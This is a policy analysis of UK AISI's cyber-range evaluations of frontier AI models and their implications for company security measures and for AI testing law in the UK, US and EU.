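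This is partly because tests take time to build. AISI earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or roughly once during five months of construction. At that rate, a range twice as demanding as anything models can do when work begins would be within their reach by the time it opens. To stay beyond their reach for another year, it would have to be about 12 times as demanding at the start (2^(17/4.7)). Even that might be too little, because length is only a rough measure of difficulty and recent models have exceeded the trend.

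CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. Zero Energy might have lasted longer without the set-up error, but models have beaten other tests similarly quickly. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, about a month after the first version had failed. On ExploitBench, the leading US models averaged 76.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 100% two months later.

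Once a model succeeds in every run, a test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Zero Energy can still compare speed and cost, but it cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a much harder network than GPT-6 Astra. It also cannot measure the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, because Sol failed every run and the Astra models succeeded in every run. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route and therefore no steps to count, so AISI gave up some precision in exchange for realism.

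One remedy is to keep replacing the test material. The rebuilt version of ExploitBench was difficult again because its flaws were recent. The fall from 100% to 39% may also have happened partly because the model had seen information about the older flaws in training, which would be another reason to use new material. But replacing a whole network every few months is much harder.

AISI plans to reuse Zero Energy with stronger isolation between its parts and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should show whether the models can get into the network as well as what they can do once inside. AISI also intends to test models from other companies, since the December results cover only OpenAI's.

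Those tests may need to happen soon. AISI said there was no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow. That is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will continue, but a company setting next year's security budget cannot wait for a test long enough to settle the question.

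## From test results to security measures in firms

AISI tests models but does not protect companies, so its results help a firm only if four conditions hold. Testing has to reveal a dangerous ability before attackers have it. The ability has to spread, because other organisations face no threat from it if it stays inside one laboratory. Knowing about the ability has to give a firm good reason to change its security measures or adopt them sooner. Finally, firms have to act on what they learn. If any of these conditions fails, testing may still help governments and developers, but it does little for a parts maker or a hospital.

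### How much warning the tests give

AISI's April results gave firms an early warning. Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview when AISI published them, and the first open-weight model known to come close to it at writing exploits, GLM-5.3, appeared about four months later. The December results gave firms less time. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published, and GPT-6 Astra had been available since September, so criminals who could get past OpenAI's safeguards could already use both. Firms got an early warning only of the open-weight equivalents, which the NCSC expects during 2027.

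Developers also announce new abilities, and Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's skills before AISI did. A government test adds confirmation from a body that doesn't sell the model, which was useful when sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. But the attacks of autumn 2026 relied on cheap models and default passwords, so a firm that followed only tests of the strongest models could have prepared for the wrong kind of attacker.

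There is better evidence that abilities spread between models. In spring 2026, a guest commentary for RUSI argued that capabilities like Mythos's were likely to spread and could not be contained as if they belonged to a single model. It cited OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a vulnerability-finding system developed by China's 360 Digital Security Group. GLM-5.3 later supported the argument. How soon abilities spread is less certain, particularly for long attacks, where open models have trailed furthest.

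### How the advice changed during 2026

The March post by AISI and the NCSC gave the first advice of the year, which was fairly optimistic. AISI said organisations that laid the right foundations early could use AI to keep an advantage over attackers as the models improved.

techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that British ministers, in their April letter, recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. They advised boards to take responsibility for security, and firms to use the Cyber Essentials certification scheme and join the NCSC's Early Warning service. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* gives leaders questions to ask, including whether their firm's programme for managing vulnerabilities has to change now that AI might reveal many more of them.

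On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They listed five actions: reduce exposure, patch faster, deal with old systems, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents. They said these were "not new, but are now urgent", and that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months. They also told executives that leaders had to be confident their controls would work during a real attack, and that having controls was not enough.

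The NCSC's December post gave more specific advice. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh told organisations to patch within hours, not days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also told them to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. Diario TI adds that firms should review risks they had previously accepted, and says the deadline of hours applies to systems that have to stay on the internet, so firms do not have to update every office laptop that quickly.

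The June advice was to "accelerate patching" and address old systems. By December, the advice included a deadline for patching and recommended unplugging some old systems. The link to testing is also clearest in December, because the NCSC published its post with AISI's results and drew on them. The June statement does not name a model or cite a test.

### What each measure blocks

Cutting internet exposure works at the earliest stages of an attack, since an outsider cannot break in through a login page they cannot reach. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* describes it as one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits aimed at an organisation, and gives priority to administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology. The firm first has to find out which systems it owns and which of them can be reached from the internet. Staff at home can still connect through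 a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that requires proof of identity. The VPN gateway itself faces the internet, so it is one of the most important systems to patch.

Patching closes a known flaw before an intruder can use it, but it does not help against a default password. Suppose ten serious flaws a year affect a firm's exposed systems. If the firm patches each one after 14 days, it has 140 days of exposure a year, counting each flaw separately. If it patches each one after 12 hours, it has five days. The benefit depends on how fast attackers are. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first known use is 80 days, so a 14-day policy is already fast enough to prevent more than half of those attacks. The deadline of hours is meant for the fast minority, such as the attempt that came 100 minutes after publication.

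A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password, so an intruder has no password to guess or to steal through a fake page. It stays on the user's phone or computer, or in their password manager, and works only with the genuine website. Where a service does not support passkeys, the NCSC recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code. An intruder who has taken over a computer may still be able to use the accounts its owner is logged in to.

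Protecting administrator accounts makes it harder for an attacker to gain wider privileges. If a technician reads email with an ordinary account and administers the network from a separate account on a separate computer, one phishing message is less likely to give the attacker control of the company's whole network.

Monitoring gives staff a chance to notice an intruder at any stage. Isolation cuts an affected machine or section off from the rest of the network, which stops the intruder from moving further. Firms need both, because an alert is useless if nobody has permission to disconnect the ordering system at 2 a.m. The NCSC also tells firms to plan how they would keep critical services running while they isolate and repair the affected systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

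At the last stage of an attack, backups let a firm restore scrambled payroll data without paying a ransom, but they do nothing about stolen designs that an extortionist threatens to publish. The measure includes testing the backups, because a firm that has never tried to restore its files may discover during an attack that the copies are incomplete. Retiring old systems removes machines that cannot be patched or monitored.

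AISI's December test offers some evidence that such defences work against AI. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the hardened network, although the older GPT-5.5 had completed the weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. The networks also differ in other ways, so this rough comparison only suggests that good defences stopped one generation of models. OpenAI released the next generation about two months later.

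### Old advice and new deadlines

A firm could have followed nearly all of this advice without anyone testing a model. In 2014 the government launched Cyber Essentials, which covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, access control and protection against malware. The case for faster patching was public eleven months before AISI's Mythos test. In May 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Haigh himself said that the advice was old and only the urgency was new.

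How much urgency is worth depends on what a measure costs. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious attack, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a measure removes and *K* its yearly cost. The measure pays for itself when

*K* < *p* × *r* × *L*.

A test can affect a firm's decision without changing the list of measures, because a firm that raises its estimate of *p* should buy measures it had previously thought too expensive. But AISI's tests do not measure *p*. Success in 12 of 12 runs on one simulated network is weak evidence of how often criminals will attack a particular firm. A firm that had already estimated *p* correctly would learn nothing it needed from the test.

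The tests better support changing priorities. On Zero Energy, automatic protection did not stop the Astra models when nobody was answering alerts. A company therefore has reason to hire someone to answer alerts at night rather than buy another blocking product. However, AISI did not test a network with defenders, so its result is clearer evidence that automatic protection has limits than that a night shift would help.

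They also make a risk analysis, the document in which a firm lists its main dangers and decides which to accept, go out of date sooner. A firm may have been right to accept a risk in 2025 because only experts could exploit it, but that decision may now be wrong. If the length of the tasks that models can complete grows about sixfold each year, as AISI's 4.7-month doubling time implies, a firm that reviews its analysis annually is always working from old assumptions. The objection is weakest here, because a firm cannot know that its assumptions are out of date unless somebody measures what the models can do.

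### AI as a defensive tool

The UK government has already used AI to make its own software more secure, in hackathons that searched published government code for flaws. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, nine public organisations spent £13,000 on tokens in a month and found 407 flaws, at about £32 each, excluding labour. One critical flaw would have let an outsider run code on a system supporting a major digital service by posting a comment on a proposed change. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

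One team passed each project through six AI agents, each challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners and had the models investigate the results. The centre concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model, and that many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well. This is encouraging for firms without access to restricted models, but the teams worked alongside specialists from AISI and the NCSC. A typical manufacturer also buys most of its software, so it would benefit mainly from searches done by its suppliers.

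Automating the response to an attack is harder. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that autonomous defence might struggle to keep up with attacks. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the victim's server, but a defender whose agent makes the same mistake stops the firm's own business. The NCSC has therefore published a way to estimate how risky each defensive action is, so that firms can start by automating the safest ones, which often only advise a person what to do.

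The NCSC is also planning Cyber Shield, a five-year programme for automated defence on a national scale. It will supply the core platform and data, and industry will build the tools, according to techUK. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea, but warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in a factory or hospital can be as disruptive as an attack. Ferguson adds that AI cannot make up for unpatched systems or for a firm not knowing what it owns. Chismon likewise tells organisations to improve their security in the traditional way now rather than wait for automated defence.

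### Regulators and large customers

Financial regulators can make advice more like an instruction. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that by early August 2026, EU financial regulators had called on firms to quickly improve how they prevent, detect and manage cyber risks from frontier AI. Banks were among the first to worry about Mythos, and the RUSI commentary cites press reports of concern about the global banking system.

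In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring new sectors under cyber regulation and give the government new powers. It had finished its committee stage in the House of Commons by May, and techUK still described it as a bill in November. The NCSC is making its Cyber Assessment Framework easier for operators of essential services to use. The framework is a more demanding standard than Cyber Essentials.

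Regulated industries seem to take security more seriously. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 54% of finance and insurance firms had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 31% of all businesses and 17% in transport and storage. Banks also have more money to lose, so regulation probably explains only part of the gap. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors.

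Large customers can put pressure on firms that no regulator covers. The government's voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, announced in spring 2026, commits signatories to making security a board responsibility, joining Early Warning and requiring Cyber Essentials in their supply chains (DSIT, 2026). The share of large businesses requiring Cyber Essentials from suppliers had already risen from 10% to 26% in a year, according to the breaches survey.

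### Whether firms act on the advice

The survey is the best guide to what British firms do. It covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, before the Mythos test, so it shows what firms were doing when the 2026 advice began.

| Measure in place, late 2025 | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
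| Policy to apply updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Some monitoring of systems or users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Backups of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% |

Only a third of businesses had a policy of applying updates within 14 days, the target for critical fixes in Cyber Essentials, according to Digitalisation World's *Cyber Essentials in 2026*. The NCSC now wants exposed systems repaired within hours. Even the government was taking eight days after speeding up its own repairs. The figure for backups looks better, but it does not show how many firms had tried restoring from their backups.

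Advice often fails to reach firms or change what they do. When interviewers asked businesses where they got information, 1% named the NCSC. Prompted with a list, 58% recognised at least one government campaign or guide. This was up from 38%, but DSIT had added two codes of practice to the list, which probably accounts for some of the increase. Of the businesses that recognised the guidance, 38% (about 22% of all businesses) had changed something as a result, and 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier.

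Certificate counts are a more recent measure. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which uses government data, counts 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026, up 19.6%. On these figures, 1.4% of firms with fewer than ten staff are certified, compared with 7.4% of those with 10 to 49, 24% of medium-sized firms and 52% of large ones. The share for large firms is probably too high because one organisation can hold several certificates. In the breaches survey, 35% of large businesses reported having a certificate.

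If the April test and the ministers' letter had sent firms rushing to certify, growth should have accelerated that spring. It did not:

| Quarter | Certificates issued | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 10,786 | 23% |
| October–December 2025 | 11,383 | 16% |
| January–March 2026 | 12,336 | 23% |
| April–June 2026 | 11,642 | 17% |

Firms need time to prepare for certification, so a response might appear only in later quarters. The figures also end before the Five Eyes statement could have had much effect. So far, they show steady growth that began before the tests. Enrolment in Early Warning rose faster, by 52% in the NCSC's reporting year, but an annual total is too coarse to distinguish any effect of the tests from that of well-publicised attacks on British companies in 2025.

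Counting certificates also does not show whether certified firms suffer less from attacks. A simple comparison could make certification look harmful, because large businesses are much more likely to certify and 69% of them reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of the smallest firms. Firms with better monitoring also notice more attacks. A fair study would compare certified and uncertified firms of the same size and sector and track their losses over several years.

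Indirect evidence favours basic security measures. According to techUK, the NCSC's review of 337 incidents found that most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses, and that even state-linked intruders often exploited flaws that already had patches. Many of those attacks should have been preventable. One charity told the survey's interviewers that cyber insurance would be prohibitively expensive without at least Cyber Essentials certification. This suggests that some insurers expect to pay less in claims to certified organisations, either because the controls work or because careful organisations are more likely to get certified.

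A certificate is also a limited guarantee. The standard level is a verified self-assessment, and only about a third of certified organisations go on to Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes an independent technical audit. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, specifies in its *Important Update* that a firm's systems must be supported on the date of certification. The certificate then lasts 12 months, during which a firm could fall behind on its updates.

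### Why small firms and factories struggle

Many small firms have nobody whose job is security. In the smallest businesses, only 3% of the people responsible for it were in a specialist IT role, and in firms with 10 to 49 staff the person responsible was most often an office manager. One owner had asked their grandchildren for recommendations. Small firms told interviewers that government guidance seemed to be for bigger organisations, and they asked for simple step-by-step instructions. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* comes close with a one-page version of the five steps, but firms still have to work out how to carry them out.

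Money is another obstacle. A small health and social care business said it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers. Most firms also have little experience of expensive attacks. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and even among medium and large firms only 5% of cases cost more than about £10,000. Surveys of this size capture rare disasters poorly, but a manager who has seen several harmless phishing emails may reasonably doubt that the next attack will be worse.

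UK government subsidies are small compared with the number of firms. In spring 2026 the government announced £90 million for cyber resilience, focused on smaller businesses and priority sectors. In November it added a £2.4 million fund that pays 75% of the cost of a new Cyber Essentials certificate. If the subsidy averaged £300, an illustrative figure, the fund would subsidise 8,000 firms, or about 0.6% of UK businesses with 1 to 49 employees.

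About two-thirds of small firms pay an outside company for security. A provider can watch a network overnight and install updates for many customers at once, so persuading one provider to patch within hours could do more than writing to hundreds of its customers. But only 22% of small firms review the security risks that their suppliers pose. The rest may not know how quickly their provider patches, or whether anyone there answers alerts at weekends.

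In factories, machine tools often outlast the software that controls them. A large manufacturer said in the survey that its machines rely on old software that would not comply with Cyber Essentials. The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities", but replacing a working production line to get a newer operating system could cost far more than a security budget allows. The December advice concerns old systems that face the internet, so a factory can often keep an old machine if it disconnects it from the internet and separates it from the office network.

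### An invented manufacturer with 200 staff

Suppose a manufacturer with 200 employees has two IT staff, six internet-facing systems and several old machine controllers connected to its office network. It has backups but has never tested them, and nobody reads security alerts at night.

AISI's April result suggests that an AI agent might be able to finish an attack once inside a network like this. The firm therefore concentrates on keeping intruders out and limiting what one stolen login can do. The December result suggests that better defences may also fail if nobody responds, so the firm adds faster patching and overnight cover. The hours below are invented.

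| Change | One-off hours | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| April: list internet-facing systems and close those it doesn't need | 40 | 24 |
| April: passkeys for all staff, separate administrator accounts | 160 | 30 |
| April: test restoring from backups | 24 | 32 |
| December: patch exposed systems within a day, including weekends | 24 | 163 |
| December: hire overnight monitoring, with authority to isolate machines | 40 | 104 |
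| December: separate old machine controllers from the internet and office | 80 | 20 |
| December: rewrite the risk analysis, review it quarterly, rehearse an attack | 30 | 54 |
| Total | 398 | 427 |

The first year takes 825 hours, half of one full-time job at 1,650 hours a year. Each later year takes about a quarter of a full-time job. The April changes need more work at the start, including half an hour for each of the 200 employees to set up a passkey. The December changes account for 80% of the yearly hours, because people have to keep checking for updates and alerts.

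At £35 an hour, the April changes cost about £3,000 a year to maintain. The December changes cost about £32,000, including £20,000 for the monitoring company. If a serious attack would cost the firm £1 million and each set of changes removes a third of the original risk, the formula above gives the yearly chance of attack at which each set pays for itself. Leaving out the one-off work, that chance is 0.9% for the April changes and about 9.6% for the December changes.

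In the survey, 1% of all businesses reported a ransomware attack in the previous year, and medium-sized firms were more than twice as likely as the smallest ones to be victims of cybercrime. The manufacturer therefore had good reason to make the April changes before anyone tested Mythos Preview. Whether it should pay for the December changes depends on how much cheap AI agents raise its risk. AISI's results can help the firm estimate that increase, but they aren't enough to determine it.

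The firm can also reduce the work the December changes require. If it moves five of its six internet-facing systems behind the VPN, its staff will need to patch only the gateway and the remaining system within a day, and will have far fewer weekend updates to install.

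## Who may test, and with what powers

Firms can use AISI's results only because OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI test their models and AISI published the results. No British law requires developers to allow such testing. The United States also relies on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it used export controls to force two models offline. The EU has binding rules.

### Britain's voluntary agreements

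AISI gets early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the UK is the only country outside the US that can examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. In November, OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI ran with the cyber safeguards off.

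Developers can also decline pre-release testing. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Infosecurity Magazine instead holds the Trump administration responsible, reporting that it had blocked testing bodies outside the US. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, which is hard to reconcile with a complete block.

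By 12 October AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Whoever was responsible for the gap in testing, AISI had no legal right to insist on access.

AISI now publishes more about named models than it used to. The business magazine Raconteur once counted detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although AISI had also tested 22 models it did not name. In 2026 it published results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and both Astra models, and a critical study of Mythos 5's behaviour. So voluntary access has not prevented AISI from publishing findings that embarrass developers. But outsiders cannot count any findings AISI kept private, so the public record may make the arrangement look better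 than it is.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these limits in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised AISI's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

### The missing British bill

UK ministers have not introduced a bill on frontier AI, although lawyers expected an AI bill in 2024, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 18 November the committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from AISI, as Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety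 claims, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds opposed compulsory testing in a BBC interview in early December, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He feared that developers would respond by withholding their models, leaving Britain with a regulatory system but "no one to regulate". The day before, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had suggested that developers must allow independent testing.

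Narayan has been more open to legislation than Reynolds. In August, Narayan said he would consider legislation if voluntary testing stopped working, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

The House of Lords is also considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan promised amendments on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in ITPro that the reporting duty might fall only on victims that run essential services, not on AI companies. Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

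A separate private member's bill would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict the resources needed to develop it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill. It has little chance of becoming law without government support.

### The American order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies met the deadline. The White House has not published the framework, so the order is the only official text available. Accounts of the framework come from people familiar with White House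 briefings, quoted in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026).

| Question | Executive order | Framework, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration |
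| When? | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | A 30-day review before release, preferably of a near-final version |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing specified; the order does not authorise compulsory licensing | Nothing reported |

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The government could therefore see the model before even a select group of defenders like Project Glasswing's. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. It is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, so AISI might have to wait until the American review ends.

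A 30-day review is long enough to run an existing test. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and its 12 runs would have taken about eight days if done one after another at the median run time. But the range took five months to build, so a 30-day review could not include a comparable new test for an unexpected ability.

The framework excludes open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Chinese developers have little reason to take part in a voluntary scheme. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies working with open models worry that customers may switch to closed models that appear to have government approval.

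*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which makes the scores unreliable. But that problem does not justify hiding who reviews a model or what happens after a bad result.

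### CAISI and the senators' letter

The order does not mention CAISI and requires the agencies only to consult the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent agency, NIST. CAISI has nevertheless become the administration's main testing body, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). In May, the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

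In June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd argued that published results help other researchers and warn companies about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI later published its assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so any ban was not total. Both models are Chinese, however, and a firm choosing its defences also needs to know what American models can do.

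On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for a coordinated national response. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted NIST and CAISI to write safety standards faster, and CAISI to have the money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted CAISI and the national laboratories to test models independently, alongside qualified outside testers.

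The requests quoted from the senators' letter do not explicitly call for a legal duty on developers, although news coverage described the senators as seeking mandatory standards. Cantwell's own plan, published six days earlier, would legally require developers to give testers access and pass independent audits before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

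### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties cover open-weight models and foreign developers that place models on the EU market, so they formally apply to the Chinese models that the American framework leaves out.

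The duty to consider hacking is more explicit in the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. Cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. But each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

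Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access. AISI has no comparable right. However, the AI Office's right to access a model is useful only if it has people who can test it.

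### Joint tests and the Paris Call

In July 2025, institutes from the UK, Singapore, Japan and several other countries, along with the European Commission, reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents. AISI led the cybersecurity part. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than decide which models were safe. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes use different tests, and the exercise partly addresses this. A common method would let one institute check another's results, but the exercise did not give any institute the right to obtain a model.

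Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta, the US or China. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a developer could decide that a test is inappropriate. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which could help other countries even without an enforcement body.

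In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He wants to pursue it through the G20 group of large economies, which the UK will chair in 2027. His office has promised details of new standards for discussion, but there is no agreement yet.

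### Could a government have held back GPT-6.2 Astra?

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, OpenAI launched it a few days later, and AISI published the results on 1 December. A government that had seen the results on 13 November and wanted to stop the launch would have had a few days to do so.

The UK could have asked OpenAI to wait or warned the public, but it could not have forced a delay because AISI can advise developers but not compel them, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In October Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but this appeal had no legal force.

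**The US** could not have stopped the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the voluntary framework, but it could probably have used export controls. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched the models, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

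Legal commentators cited by the University of Surrey called the restriction on Anthropic the first use of export controls on a live AI service. It worked as a general ban only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A company that could check would be able to keep serving Americans, including criminals, while foreign defenders would still be cut off. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that in June, British hospitals and financial firms lost access without warning to tools they were using.

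The threat of such controls may be enough. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary framework as backed by that threat. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, after pressure from the administration, OpenAI said on 26 June it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default. The general launch followed on 9 July.

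**The EU** could have acted later, but probably not within a few days. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making such a request, it would have to gather evidence, usually through its own evaluation, and it might hold talks with the developer. The Commission could therefore force GPT-6.2 Astra off the European market some time after release, but the Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

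The American AI Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would make it clearer who may test models and with what powers. Introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, it would give the NSA 30 days to review a covered model before deployment, with a possible 30-day extension. If the NSA had received GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, when AISI's tests began, it would have had until 10 December, or 9 January with the extension. Deployment would then generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

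The British committee's proposed regulator could also have blocked the launch, but only in Britain. Criminals elsewhere could still have used the model to attack British firms, which could not have used it to defend themselves. A British ban would therefore work best as pressure on the developer or as part of an international agreement. The American government has more influence over OpenAI because the company is based in the United States.

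### Voluntary access and compulsory testing

The best argument for voluntary access is AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave AISI access to the model before release, and AISI later published results that supported OpenAI's rating of the model as dangerous. A law could require access, but testers also need the developer's engineers to explain the model and help when something breaks. Companies may share more with testers they trust than with testers who are collecting evidence against them.

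The developer's incentives can be set out simply. Let *B* be the benefit of cooperating, including expert advice and government goodwill, and *D* the cost of any delay. Let *q* be the chance that the tester publishes something damaging and *H* the resulting loss. A developer that cares only about money volunteers a model when

*B* > *D* + *q* × *H*.

A tougher tester raises *q* and so risks losing access. If testing is compulsory, the developer must either accept the test or give up the profit *M* from selling in that country. It will stay in the market if *M* exceeds *D* + *q* × *H*. Britain is a smaller market than the US or the EU, so Reynolds' fear is more reasonable for Britain than for either of them. But avoiding compulsion does not guarantee access either, since Britain had no such law and still did not get early access to Mythos 5.1.

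Compulsory testing would most affect developers that do not volunteer. They may have the most to hide, and a voluntary system gives the public no official result for their models. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Anthropic, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), has supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is transparent and based on technical facts. But it objected to the June ban, which in its view would halt nearly all new releases if applied to the whole industry.

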